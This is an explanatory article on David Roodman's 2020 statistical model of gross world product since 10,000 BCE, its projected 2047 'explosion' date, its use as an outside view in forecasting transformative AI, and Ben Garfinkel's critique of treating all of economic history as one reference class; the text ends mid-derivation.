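# David Roodman's growth model as an outside view in AI forecasting

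## What an outside view is, and why Roodman took one of economic growth

David Roodman's growth model is a statistical description of how gross world product (GWP) has grown since 10,000 BCE. GWP is the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Roodman built the model at Open Philanthropy, the American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, and released it in June 2020. GWP has grown superexponentially over this period, meaning that its percentage growth rate has tended to rise as the economy got larger. The fitted curve, extended forward, reaches infinity around 2047.

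Roodman does not expect that to happen. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) offers the curve as an "outside view", a historical base rate to weigh against the usual expectation of slow and steady growth. He also names AI as the most plausible cause of any new acceleration. Some readers have therefore asked whether the curve is a reason to expect transformative AI sooner than they otherwise would. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

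### Inside and outside views

The idea goes back to *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report for the US Defense Department by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who published it as a paper in 1979. They distinguished two kinds of information a forecaster may have. Singular information is about the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional or base-rate information is about how similar cases turned out, such as how many copies novels usually sell. The set of similar cases is the reference class. They argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable. A builder who plans a project from its parts tends to finish late, because at least one delay is likely even when each possible delay is unlikely.

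The report called these habits of thought the "internal" and "external" approaches. Kahneman and the business scholar Dan Lovallo coined "inside view" and "outside view" around 1993, as Lovallo recalls in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*. Lovallo regrets the choice because people take "outside" to mean an outsider's opinion, when he and Kahneman meant statistical data.

Kahneman and Tversky proposed five steps for correcting an intuitive forecast and illustrated them with the example of a publisher predicting a book's sales.

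1. Choose a reference class. It could be books by the same author, books on the same topic or all hard-cover novels. A broad class supplies better statistics but may hold books too unlike this one.
2. Estimate the distribution of outcomes in that class. Suppose such books sell 4,000 copies on average.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the particulars of the case. The publisher likes the manuscript and guesses 12,000.
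4. Judge how well such guesses predict outcomes. The publisher believes that, given two manuscripts, he would pick the better seller 80% of the time. Doubling that share and subtracting one gives 0.6, a rough measure of predictability that runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect foresight).
5. Move the guess towards the class average by the amount that predictability warrants: 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

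With no predictability the answer would be 4,000, and with perfect predictability it would be 12,000. The outside view thus corrects the inside view without replacing it, and the size of the correction depends on the fourth step.

The evidence behind this advice is uneven. Roodman credits Kahneman and Tversky with finding that outside views improve accuracy when added to inside ones. Their report documents the biases, but they wrote that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedures they recommended, and they offered them as suggestions. Lovallo describes a later success in which he and the economist Colin Camerer used a reference class of 40 similar films to predict box-office takings with an average error of 25%, where a studio head put the studio's own error at 100%. But a forecaster can compare a film with hundreds of others, while there is only one world economy. Kahneman and Tversky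 warned that long-term forecasting always lacks directly relevant distributional data, because the relevant distribution lies in the future. The forecaster has to estimate it from past outcomes and an assumed trend. A forecast of a century of world growth depends mostly on that estimate, which Roodman made with an equation.

### The growth equation

Leaving random shocks aside, the core of the model is

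g = s·y^B

where y is output, g is its annual growth rate, s is a positive constant and B is the scale effect, the exponent that says how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy.

If B is 0, the growth rate is always s, so output grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. If B is between 0 and 1, the growth rate rises with output, but less than proportionally. At B = 0.5, for example, doubling output multiplies the growth rate by about 1.4. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to output, so doubling output doubles the growth rate.

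If B is positive, output becomes infinite at a finite date. The growth rate g is proportional to y^B, so its percentage growth is B times that of y, or B·g. In absolute terms, g therefore rises at the rate B·g². The reciprocal, 1/g, changes at the rate −B·g²/g², or −B, so it falls by the same amount every year. It reaches zero after 1/(B·g) years, when the growth rate and output both become infinite. The table shows the result for an economy now growing at 4% a year.

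| Scale effect B | Effect on the growth rate when output doubles | Years until infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | never |
| 0.1 | × 1.07 | 250 |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | 50 |
| 1 | × 2 | 25 |

Doubling times give the same result. At B = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so output doubles infinitely many times within twice the length of the first doubling. A small B makes the date when output becomes infinite much later, but still finite. Halving today's growth rate doubles the time left until that date.

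Exponential growth also passes every limit eventually, but it never becomes infinite in a finite time. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, Roodman (2020) repeats a joke by Robert Solow, whose model of steady growth is standard in economics, that it is one thing for a quantity to exceed any bound eventually and another for it to exceed any stated bound "before Christmas". In this literature, "explosion" means growth that becomes infinite by a finite date, which can happen in the mathematics but not in a real economy.

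### Three earlier extrapolations

The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, applied the equation to world population in the journal *Science* in 1960, sixty years before Roodman's paper. By Roodman's account, they began from the odd fact that exponential growth requires no contact between people. Two populations that each grow at 2% a year still grow at 2% when counted together. But real people compete for resources and copy one another's inventions, and the number of these encounters depends on the size of the population. If copying outweighs competition, a larger population has a higher growth rate and B is positive.

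They fitted the curve to two thousand years of population estimates and announced that the population would become infinite on "doomsday", Friday, 13 November 2026. Roodman takes the Friday the 13th as a sign that they were joking, and suspects they chose the date somewhat informally before fitting the rest of the curve.

As that date approached, world population was finite and its growth was slowing. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, gives a population of 8.30 billion on 1 July 2026 and growth of 0.83% for the year. The curve had fitted two millennia of data, but it failed within a few years of the paper's publication because families began to have fewer children as they grew richer, which the equation does not account for. Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, dates the peak to 1963, at just over 2% a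 year, and the rate has since more than halved. Roodman says in the post that the miss should instil humility in anyone who tries such a forecast. He adds that growth in total output has slowed less than population growth. He chose to model GWP partly because he thinks output indicates the capacity to innovate better than population does.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer extended the population record back a million years and, building on work by the demographer Ronald Lee, gave the equation an economic mechanism. More people produce more ideas, and better technology raises output. When income per person stays near subsistence, the extra output supports still more people. According to Roodman, Kremer is the only predecessor to have fitted such a model to data with econometrics. Kremer's estimate of B for population was 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112, which implies that a doubling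 of population multiplied its growth rate by about 2.3. His data ended in 1960, so the estimate leaves out the slowdown that made population fall short of von Foerster's curve.

Robin Hanson, also an economist, worked with output instead of population and covered two million years. In a 2000 paper he described history as a sequence of exponential eras, each with a fixed growth rate and each eventually overtaken by a faster one. Growth therefore accelerates only in the few transitions between eras, such as the move to farming and later to industry. From the timing and size of these transitions, Hanson projected another era in which the economy would double within days. A finite number of such eras never produces infinite output, though Roodman points out that an unending cascade of them would. Whether the record shows one continuous acceleration or a handful of jumps matters a good deal for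 what it can predict, and is part of the later dispute over the reference class.

### What Roodman wanted to test

Roodman states the inside view of this century's growth before challenging it. Even in the United Nations' high projection, population growth slows from about 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. Income per person in the United States, long one of the most advanced economies, has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Some countries have grown faster, but mostly while catching up, and Japan's rapid growth ended once it had caught up. Adding 0.7% and 1.7% implies that world economic growth will settle at roughly 2.5% a year or less.

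Each part of that argument is reasonable, but Roodman questions the period it draws on, because the growth rate has changed markedly at least twice in ten thousand years, with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and hardly anyone foresaw either. He lists things that could break the present pattern in either direction: climate change, nuclear winter, an engineered pandemic, or machines that surpass the human brain at planning and acting in complex situations. To estimate how often growth has departed from its course, he takes what he calls a "radically outside view", ignoring all such specifics and examining only how the growth rate has varied with the level of GWP.

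Roodman's analysis covers the first two of the publisher's five steps, a reference class and a distribution. He does not measure predictability or compute a corrected forecast. He writes that an outside view carries no presumption "that it should dominate other views", and that forecasters need not blend views by formula. Often, he says, "the informal friction between multiple perspectives" helps them most. He therefore gives readers no rule for how far the curve should change their forecasts.

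The exercise also departs from the usual use of base rates. Kahneman and Tversky conceded that their procedure tends to give conservative predictions, close to the class average and very unlikely to fall outside the range of what has been observed. Roodman's projection goes far beyond that range because the pattern he extrapolates is growth's tendency to accelerate. The usual argument for outside views, that they protect against completely unrealistic predictions, therefore gives his projection little support.

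Open Philanthropy was interested for practical reasons. It funded causes such as pandemic preparedness and AI safety, and had to decide how much to care about people far in the future and which events could end civilisation. Roodman wrote in the post that if growth might accelerate again, the future could differ from the present "to a mind-boggling degree". He came to think that any system whose growth rate rises with its size is inherently unstable, and that output might spike, plunge or do some of both. This wide range of possible futures gave a funder reason to try to make the bad ones less likely.

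### The 2020 draft and the text of 2026

The main text of that post never uses the phrase "outside view". The paper's title included it from the start, but Roodman's abstract for the 2020 draft mentions neither Kahneman and Tversky nor base rates. The abstract opens with questions about how likely large negative shocks are, whether the agricultural and industrial revolutions were one-offs, and whether growth is exponential or superexponential. It then presents the work as "the first internally consistent statistical model of world economic history".

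In May 2026 Roodman posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv with a different abstract, which begins with Kahneman and Tversky's case for challenging inside views with outside ones, states the 2.5% expectation, and introduces the model as a way "to test that view". Roodman develops the same argument in the introduction and returns to it in the conclusion, where he says that a naïve inside view underestimates how unstable the human system is. The title page is still dated 15 June 2020, but the blog (Roughly) Daily (2020) quoted the older abstract on 27 June 2020, so Roodman probably rewrote the opening later without changing the date.

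Both abstracts give the same main results, including the median explosion year of 2047, but Roodman uses them for a different purpose in the newer one. In the 2020 abstract, he reported that the model poorly fits the surge of the nineteenth century and the steady growth of recent decades, and that adding natural resources to the model can turn explosion into implosion. In the newer abstract, he omits both points (though he mentions the poor fit in the conclusion) and instead argues from theory that economists can explain accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. This argument makes the expectation of 2.5% look less secure, but it does not show that twelve thousand years of GWP are the right reference class for the next hundred years.

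## The 2020 estimate from twelve thousand years of output

### The data

Roodman's preferred series has 36 values of GWP, from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. Each value is world population multiplied by average income. His population figures come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of population history up to 1400, and mainly from the economic historian Angus Maddison after that. Maddison also estimated average income for the years 1 and 1000 and for many dates from 1500 on. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplies Maddison's figure for bare subsistence, $400 a year, by four million people. To fill the gaps before 1500, he assumes that income moved in step with population.

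The ancient part of the series therefore mostly tracks population, which grows about 110-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1500 CE, while income per person grows by a little over half. The method for filling gaps can also get the direction of a change wrong. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death, but Roodman's world average falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because population fell.

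He gives uncertain figures less weight, using margins of error from HYDE, a database built for climate modelling. The margins run from ±1% for 2000 to ±25% for 1700, ±75% for 1 CE and ±100% for 10,000 BCE. An observation with margin h gets the weight 1/(1 + 2h²), so the oldest values count a third as much as the newest. Only eight of the 36 observations come from before the Common Era, while twelve date from 1820 or later.

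### The equation with losses and luck

The core equation, g = s·y^B, has no losses and no randomness. Roodman's full version adds both:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Over a very short time dt, output Y changes by dY, which has three parts.

- **Reinvestment**, s·Y^(1+B): people put some of their output back into whatever makes them productive. Dividing by Y gives the growth rate s·Y^B, with its scale effect.
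- **Depreciation**, δ·Y: tools wear out and knowledge disappears at a constant percentage rate, which makes δ negative.
- **Shocks**, the term with dW: at every instant, dW adds a fresh random push up or down, and σ sets its strength.

Because output determines later growth, the effects of a shock to output accumulate. In Roodman's example, people invent the wheel a thousand years early in one simulated history and never invent it in another.

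Kremer had instead used least squares. He calculated the growth expected between two dates from the population at the first date, and treated the rest as error. Roodman objects that this handles gaps of different lengths inconsistently. If good luck raises output in the first half of a decade, the larger economy then grows faster in the second half, so extreme outcomes after ten years are more likely than two separate five-year errors would suggest. Least squares uses the same simple kind of error for every gap, though the gaps in the GWP series range from nine years to 5,000. In Roodman's equation the shocks arrive continuously, and he can calculate the probability of each level of output after an interval of any length. He then finds the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the recorded history most probable.

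Roodman tried both least squares and his own method on simulated histories in which he had set B at 0.552. The least-squares estimates were slightly too high on average and had a standard deviation of 0.136. His method's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05 and almost no bias. The comparison favours his method because his equation generated the histories, and he acknowledges that theory guaranteed the result.

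Roodman chose the shock term's odd form for convenience. It turns the equation into one that the mathematician William Feller solved in 1951 and that financial economists later adopted, so Roodman can calculate exact probabilities. But it also means that B governs both the size of the shocks and the acceleration of growth. He concedes that this may distort the model's estimate of how random economic history has been.

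### The 2047 result

The preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. A doubling of output has therefore tended to multiply the growth rate by about 1.5. A statistical test firmly rejects exponential growth. Among the model's possible futures from 2019, the median explosion year is 2047, and the chance that output never explodes is about 10^−69.

The median year has a standard error of 8 years, which measures how precisely the data determine the median. Individual futures also vary around the median by chance. With the best estimates, Roodman's formula puts nine in ten explosions between about 2039 and 2059.

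Roodman had hoped that randomness would make explosion possible but avoidable. In the estimated model it is almost unavoidable, because depreciation is only about 0.003% a year and outweighs reinvestment only when world output is below roughly $70 million, a millionth of its 2019 level. To escape explosion, the model economy would need a run of bad luck long enough to shrink it to about that size. The figure of 10^−69 accounts only for the shocks in the equation, so it does not measure humanity's safety from nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

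All these numbers depend on the equation having the right structure. The simulations account for random shocks and imprecise estimates of the four parameters but, as Roodman notes in his post, not for uncertainty about the form of the model. That uncertainty can matter more than anything the standard error covers. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs 2026), points out that von Foerster's population "doomsday" also had a margin of error, five and a half years either way. No margin calculated from the earlier data could have allowed for the later fall in fertility.

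### Other data, other dates

Roodman repeated the estimate with different samples and with altered ancient figures.

| Data | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one value a decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual values after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, one value a decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, annual values after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
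| Preferred sample, uncertain values lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred sample, uncertain values raised | 0.62 | 2043 |

In the last two rows, Roodman divided or multiplied the oldest values by about 2.7 and barely changed the newest. Even errors that large in the ancient figures move the date by only three or four years. How he treats the period since 1950 matters much more. He mildly prefers one value a decade because annual figures include booms and slumps that soon reverse, which would make B look too small. His argument is reasonable, but using one value a decade brings the median forward by 26 years.

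Roodman prefers to start in 10,000 BCE partly because earlier figures are conjectural, and partly because language, which appeared 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, changed how ideas spread. The longest series, with annual values after 1950, also gives the strange result that an economy starting at the level of 1 million BCE has only about a 2% chance of ever taking off. Perhaps humanity was lucky, and only a species that took off could calculate these odds. Another explanation is that the model is substantially incomplete, which Roodman thinks it surely is.

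As a further check, Roodman used a GWP series by the economist Brad De Long, who estimated ancient incomes differently and added a fourfold increase since 1800 to allow for better and more varied goods. That series ends in 2000, so Roodman cut his own off at the same year. De Long's figures gave a median explosion date of 2022, and Roodman's gave 2031. Roodman takes this as a sign that the result does not depend much on how one reconstructs ancient incomes. But extending his own series from 2000 to 2019 delayed the projected explosion by sixteen years, from 2031 to 2047.

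The choice of variable has an even larger effect. Fitting the equation to world population gives almost the same B, 0.56, but a median explosion year of 2175, presumably because fertility has fallen. The equation fits income per person badly, with the typical simulated history exploding before 6600 BCE. Roodman considers GWP the most suitable variable because people reinvest output, not average income.

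### How well the model fits

Roodman simulated 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BCE, and actual GWP stays mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. This close fit is partly expected, since he had chosen the parameters to match the same data. In a harder test, he fitted the model only to the values before a given date, simulated forward to that date and checked where actual GWP fell among the results. If the model is right, the actual values should be spread evenly across the percentiles of the simulated results, with no pattern from one to the next.

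The deviations from the model's predictions show a pattern. According to Roodman's post, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of what the model predicted from earlier history. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though the model's data by then included some of the industrial revolution. The four values since 1990 are all low. In a formal test of the preferred fit, each deviation tends to resemble the one before (p = 0.007), although the model requires them to be independent. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model implies.

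At 2019 output, the fitted equation gives expected growth of about 7% a year, but GWP in Roodman's own series grew by only 3.6% a year between 2010 and 2019. Growth has not picked up since. The International Monetary Fund projects 3.1% for 2026 and 3.2% for 2027, according to Our World in Data's *How fast is the global economy growing*.

Such a gap can be hard to see on a graph of total output for a long time, because the total keeps rising after its growth rate has stopped accelerating. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that von Foerster's population formula gave roughly the right totals until the 1990s, long after population growth had begun to slow. Roodman leaves open whether the slowdown in GWP is permanent or a pause of a century or so.

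### Trend and mechanism

The estimate uses one variable, GWP, and no facts about AI, so a breakthrough in AI would leave it unchanged until the breakthrough affected GWP. Roodman argues that his curve has a mechanism behind it because it is a special case of standard models of economic growth. Critics had complained that a widely reported forecast of the American coronavirus epidemic lacked a mechanism, since it fitted a hump-shaped curve to the data without modelling how the virus spreads.

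In Solow's model, labour, capital, skills and technology together produce output, and people reinvest part of that output in capital and skills. Labour and technology grow at constant rates that the model does not explain. If these two inputs matter enough, they keep the whole economy's growth steady. Steady growth therefore follows from an assumption that is awkward over thousands of years, because richer societies spend more on innovation. Roodman drops that assumption and lets people reinvest output in every input, including technology.

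A small example in the post shows the effect. An economy starts with one unit of each input and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment adds one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skill doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Reinvestment is now four times as large, so in the next generation each input rises from 2 to 6 and output reaches 6 × 6 = 36, a ninefold increase after a fourfold one. Technology drives the acceleration because one person's use of an idea does not stop anyone else from using it, so a single discovery can raise productivity everywhere.

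In the general version, Roodman finds that growth is steady only if the parameters balance exactly, and that otherwise the economy decays or explodes. It can explode even if ideas become harder to find, which he measures with a number, φ. This number is zero if a given amount of research spending adds the same amount to technology however advanced technology already is, and negative if it adds less as technology advances. With his illustrative values for the other parameters, the economy remains unstable as long as φ is above −9. American data for 1930 to 2015, from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, imply a φ of about −3.

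Steady growth is also hard to explain in theory. The economist Charles Jones suggests that it comes from steady population growth. But in the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person hardly changed. Roodman therefore finds it hard to rule out that two centuries of steady growth are a temporary departure from acceleration, though his own model fits those two centuries poorly.

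An equation for GWP alone can approximate a model with several inputs. When the inputs feed one another, they all reach infinity at the same moment, and each follows the one-variable equation more closely as that moment approaches. But the approximation holds only once growth has taken off. For most of the twelve thousand years, people lived near subsistence, and population growth absorbed most of the gains. Roodman admits that a single variable may fail to reproduce both that long near-standstill and the later take-off.

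Theory therefore gives reasons to expect a positive B, which sets the shape of the projection, but the value of 0.55, and so the year 2047, comes from the historical record. That value implies a φ of about 0.2, which is close to constant returns from research, whereas recent American data imply sharply falling returns. Roodman accepts that ideas may have become harder to find in the past 50 years but sees no clear trend over the longer period. The recent data may be more relevant, though, to a forecast of the next few decades.

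### What Roodman makes of infinity

Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the equation is being used outside the range where it works, and asks what it leaves out. One thing it leaves out is the time real inventions take to be adopted, because it treats innovation as a continuous stream that spreads around the world instantly. The small economy in the example above moves in steps of a generation, so its output keeps growing, from 1 to 4, 36 and 1,764, but never reaches infinity.

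Later work on AI supports this point. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) proves that if AI systems build better successors and each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, capability can outgrow any exponential but cannot become infinite by a finite date. For capability to become infinite by then, the rounds would have to shorten towards zero quickly enough. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) find that a fixed delay also prevents explosion in their model of AI software. Without the delay, random shocks spread the explosion over a range of possible dates but do not change the conditions under which it happens. Roodman similarly found that randomness did not remove the infinity from his model. These results concern AI research, not GWP, and they still allow extremely fast growth.

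Roodman takes the projected infinity to mean that, if the long-run pattern continues, growth will accelerate greatly again but remain finite. He considers AI the most plausible way for this to happen. People have already built machines that move, fly and calculate, and he thinks machines that could plan and act in complex surroundings would make major new kinds of production possible. He also suggests that a future AI calculating GWP might include the welfare of artificial minds. The choice of AI is his own judgement, since nothing in the GWP series singles it out from other possible causes, and he does not offer 2047 as a date for its arrival.

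Roodman takes collapse equally seriously. The one-variable equation leaves out the energy and natural resources that production uses up. Adding a fixed stock of resources to his model with several inputs does not prevent explosion, so he ran a simulation in which resources renew themselves by 0.1% a year while production depletes them. At first, the slow growth in resources brings the take-off forward by about a thousand years. The booming economy then depletes resources far faster than they recover, and output plunges to zero.

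Roodman hopes this is unrealistic. The model fixes the rate at which output damages resources, but people could respond to the damage, for example by switching to cleaner energy. He uses the simulation to argue that a model of accelerating growth need not end in infinity, so the infinities in simpler versions are no reason to reject all such models. In the simulation, the rate at which production depletes resources determines whether the acceleration ends in abundance or ruin. Roodman chose that rate for illustration, and it would be hard to estimate from the GWP series, which contains no worldwide collapse.

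## The dispute over whether all of history is one reference class

Roodman's estimate assumes that one equation, with the same few parameters, produced all 36 of his GWP values. If farming and industry each changed how economies grow, most of the twelve thousand years may be a poor reference class for the coming decades. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised this objection in September 2020, three months after Roodman published. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) examines what he calls the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, the claim that from the start of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate of total output tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy. Garfinkel took the hypothesis from Kremer and had written nearly all of his critique before Roodman's paper appeared.

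Roodman mostly compares accelerating growth with growth at a constant rate, while Garfinkel compares a long, gradual acceleration with a single rise in the growth rate in the centuries around the industrial revolution. An economy whose growth rate rose only once would fail Roodman's test for constant growth even though it never followed his curve.

### The evidence before 1700

Much of Garfinkel's case concerns the quality of the early figures. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He considers many of the other early values little better than "armchair guesses".

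Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who defended continuous acceleration in the discussion under Garfinkel's post, showed how much the evidence of a speed-up can depend on the population estimate for 1 CE. Suppose world population grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, which is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But suppose the usual figure for 1 CE is too low and population only doubled between then and 1500. The same reasoning gives a hundredfold increase before 1 CE, which is much more believable, and the evidence of a speed-up largely disappears. Christiano thought an error of that size quite possible and provisionally accepted Garfinkel's point about these centuries.

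Garfinkel also fitted the growth equation to population, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding one observation at a time. The scale effect B was not clearly above zero until he included data up to about 1750. With data up to 1700, its confidence interval ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. When he gave longer intervals more weight, B was above zero for most of the record, but mainly because of one observation, the growth between 10,000 and 5,000 BCE, when farming began. Without that observation, B was again indistinguishable from zero until about the industrial revolution.

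He also warns that fitting the whole record at once, including the industrial revolution, may give a positive B only because growth rose once and stayed higher. The regression would find a positive B even for an economy that did not grow at all before 1700 and then grew at a steady 2%.

Roodman replied that the critique mostly tests whether B equals 1, Kremer's approximate value, when the question is whether B is above 0. Any positive value, including his own estimate of 0.55, leads to an explosion. He suggested that a paper rejecting only B = 1 should be titled as a question about whether Kremer was wrong. Garfinkel called this "a completely valid criticism" and explained that he had begun with B = 1 and only partly revised the document. Garfinkel's interval for the data up to 1700 includes zero, but its upper end is close to Roodman's estimate. The early figures are therefore evidence against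 Kremer's value, but they do little to distinguish exponential growth from a curve like Roodman's.

Archaeology offers some independent evidence. Researchers estimate a region's past population by counting the human remains, pieces of charcoal and other deposits that radiocarbon dating assigns to each period. Most of the graphs Garfinkel reviewed show a short, steep rise, often followed by a flat or falling population. The researchers often attribute the rise to the start of intensive agriculture. Roodman called this his favourite part of the critique, because it suggests that farming, like industry, brought distinct accelerations in different regions.

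Christiano distrusted the method for societies that were changing how they lived and what they left behind. He also noted that simulated histories with continuous but random growth often look like two curves joined together. Garfinkel had worked from published graphs without analysing the underlying data, and he thought there was about a one in three chance that the graphs provided almost no evidence on the dispute.

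### What counts as a good fit

Roodman's other statistical objection was that neither Garfinkel nor most earlier writers had said what would count as a good fit. Suppose the model is y = f(t) + e, where f is a curve over time and e is the error. If e can be anything, every curve fits, even the Manhattan skyline, because e can make up any difference between the curve and the data. Testing the fit therefore requires assumptions about e, usually that the errors average zero and do not depend on one another. A wrong curve tends to violate those assumptions because it is too low or too high for many observations in a row.

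In Garfinkel's example of an economy that is stagnant until 1700, the regression would give a positive B, but the pattern in its errors could show that the curve was wrong. Kremer had checked the errors in his regressions for such problems, and Roodman thought Garfinkel went too far in dismissing those regressions. Garfinkel conceded that he had never stated what would confirm the hypothesis. He then proposed as a condition that the estimate of B should not be significantly below 0.5, given accurate population data from 5000 BCE to 1700 and a plausible treatment of random shocks. He had used only ordinary regression errors, and acknowledged that Roodman's method might give a different answer.

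Roodman's standard also counts against his own model, because its errors form a pattern. He built the model partly to find out whether the apparent revolutions could be random variation around one smooth acceleration. He told Garfinkel that, within the model's structure, "the answer was no", and he accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes.

Christiano defended the smooth model because it was simpler. A model of history as three exponential eras has more parameters than Roodman's equation, so it should fit better, but he thought it fit the centuries since 1500 terribly. He also thought it inconsistent to distrust early estimates as guesswork while trusting the traditional story of two revolutions, which rests on similar guesswork.

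Garfinkel thought the most likely alternative was irregular growth in each era, under a rough ceiling on how fast that kind of economy could grow. He did not insist on three clean exponentials. A transition from one kind of economy to another could take several centuries and follow no neat curve, and the spread of American potatoes and maize after 1500 gave population an unusual boost. His view of irregular growth under a ceiling is realistic but hard to test, since almost any historical record would fit it.

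### Whether industry changed the process

The statistical dispute reflects a disagreement about causes. After reading the history, Garfinkel said he would find it "very surprising" if one variable, a noise term and a few stable parameters could describe ten thousand years of growth. In an addendum, he explained why he leans towards a "phase transition", in which the industrial revolution removed a barrier to growth or started a new feedback loop.

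He argues that before industry, nearly all energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned, so the amount of fertile land limited production. Growth came largely from new crops, newly cleared land and wider markets. Fossil fuels lifted the limit on energy, and science and invention then contributed much more to growth. He also notes that countries of similar size can grow at very different rates. South Korea's growth may have been about ten times North Korea's for much of their history, which he attributes to institutions. If bad institutions can hold back one country, barriers of some kind could have held back every country before 1800.

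Roodman answered that economists use "technology" to mean whatever raises the output a society gets from given inputs, which includes institutions and culture. Larger populations may improve these too, since more societies try different arrangements and copy what works. Garfinkel doubted that institutions accumulate the way inventions do.

China is a difficult case for the view that scale drove the acceleration. It had about thirty times Britain's population, yet historians generally find little technological progress there while Britain was industrialising. Garfinkel cites estimates that China's industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 and that income per person fell by about a quarter. One reply in the discussion was that random delays of around 500 years are normal in models like Roodman's at that stage of history, so China might have industrialised a few centuries later.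 That makes the two accounts compatible, but then the timing of the industrial revolution provides little evidence for choosing between them.

The economic historian Anton Howes suggested how uneven gains from individual innovations might add up to smooth growth in total output. Each innovation brings large gains to its early adopters, then smaller gains as it spreads to everyone who can use it. When many innovations arrive close together, total output can look exponential, and when they are rare it looks stagnant. An innovation's effect on the total also depends on the size of its sector. A great advance in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have raised total output, because most people were farmers. On this account, a measured acceleration could partly reflect which sectors innovation happened in, as well as how much of it there was.

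### What a history of jumps would predict

If growth did come in jumps, the forecast depends on whether there will be another. Roodman put significant weight on the possibility that the jumps are all in the past. But he pointed out that Hanson, whose model consists of separate exponential eras, also expected a great acceleration within the next century, so rejecting the smooth curve is not enough to justify a forecast of steady growth.

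He also complained that he had seen no simple theory of episodic growth, with equations in which the current state of the economy determines when the next jump comes. Garfinkel replied that economists have built several models of a single transition, including one in which industry overtakes agriculture once technology is advanced enough. Roodman's own paper surveys more than a dozen studies of the major economic transitions, most of them about the industrial revolution. These models only partly address the complaint, because a model of the shift from farms to factories gives no reason to expect another transition after it.

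Garfinkel agreed that the practical difference might be modest. Someone convinced by the episodic account could note that growth has jumped twice and ask how likely another jump is. He thought the answer would exceed 50%, depending on the forecaster's starting assumptions, but would be lower than the figure from Roodman's curve. That is the probability of a jump at any future time. Hanson can estimate a date for the next transition only by assuming that it will resemble the few earlier ones in timing and size.

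Holden Karnofsky, Roodman's colleague at Open Philanthropy, relied on the long-run growth record in a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he considers what would follow if better data overturned that record. His best guess is that the record fits accelerating growth reasonably but ambiguously. If it did not, he would turn to Hanson's eras, which still suggest a good chance of explosive growth this century. Most of his conclusions would still hold, but with somewhat weaker arguments. He concedes there is no strong reason for new eras to follow any pattern.

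His conclusion also depends on which replacement he chooses. Another participant in the discussion under Garfinkel's post proposed that the supply of transformative innovations is finite and that people found most of them in the past 200 years. Growth would then slow towards zero. Like Hanson's account, this one broadly fits a history of slow growth in the past and fast growth in the present.

Christiano thought the dispute should change his forecast very little. He expects accelerations to arrive on a timescale set by how quickly the economy is doubling, so a fast-growing economy has a fair chance of one within decades. He summarised the historical evidence on whether a great acceleration is coming soon as "maybe, maybe not". That is still a large change for anyone who assumed the future would resemble the recent past, and it led him to look at what is happening in technology. Measuring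 time in doublings also gives recent evidence more weight, because world output has doubled several times since 1950 while its growth rate has not risen. He accepted that decades of stagnating growth rates make further stagnation more likely.

Roodman warned against treating inside and outside views as a strict dichotomy, or even as two ends of a scale. Seeing history as a smooth acceleration and seeing it as a series of eras are both outside views, and he thought a comparison with bacterial colonies could be called one too. A forecaster choosing among them has to judge what caused past growth and whether those causes still operate, which requires the kind of specific knowledge an outside view was supposed to set aside.

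### Starting from recent growth

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, asked how much the projection depends on ignoring the economy's recent growth rate. His *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30% a year.

The model's median growth rate for 2020 was 7%, but gross world product had grown by about 3.5% a year over the previous two decades, and the leading economies had grown by about 2%. Davidson made the model start at these lower rates and recalculated the median date at which growth reaches 30%.

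A simplified calculation, without shocks or depreciation, shows why the date moves so much. Since 1/g falls by B each year, the time needed to go from a growth rate g₀ to a higher rate g₁ is

(1/B) × (1/g₀ − 1/g₁)

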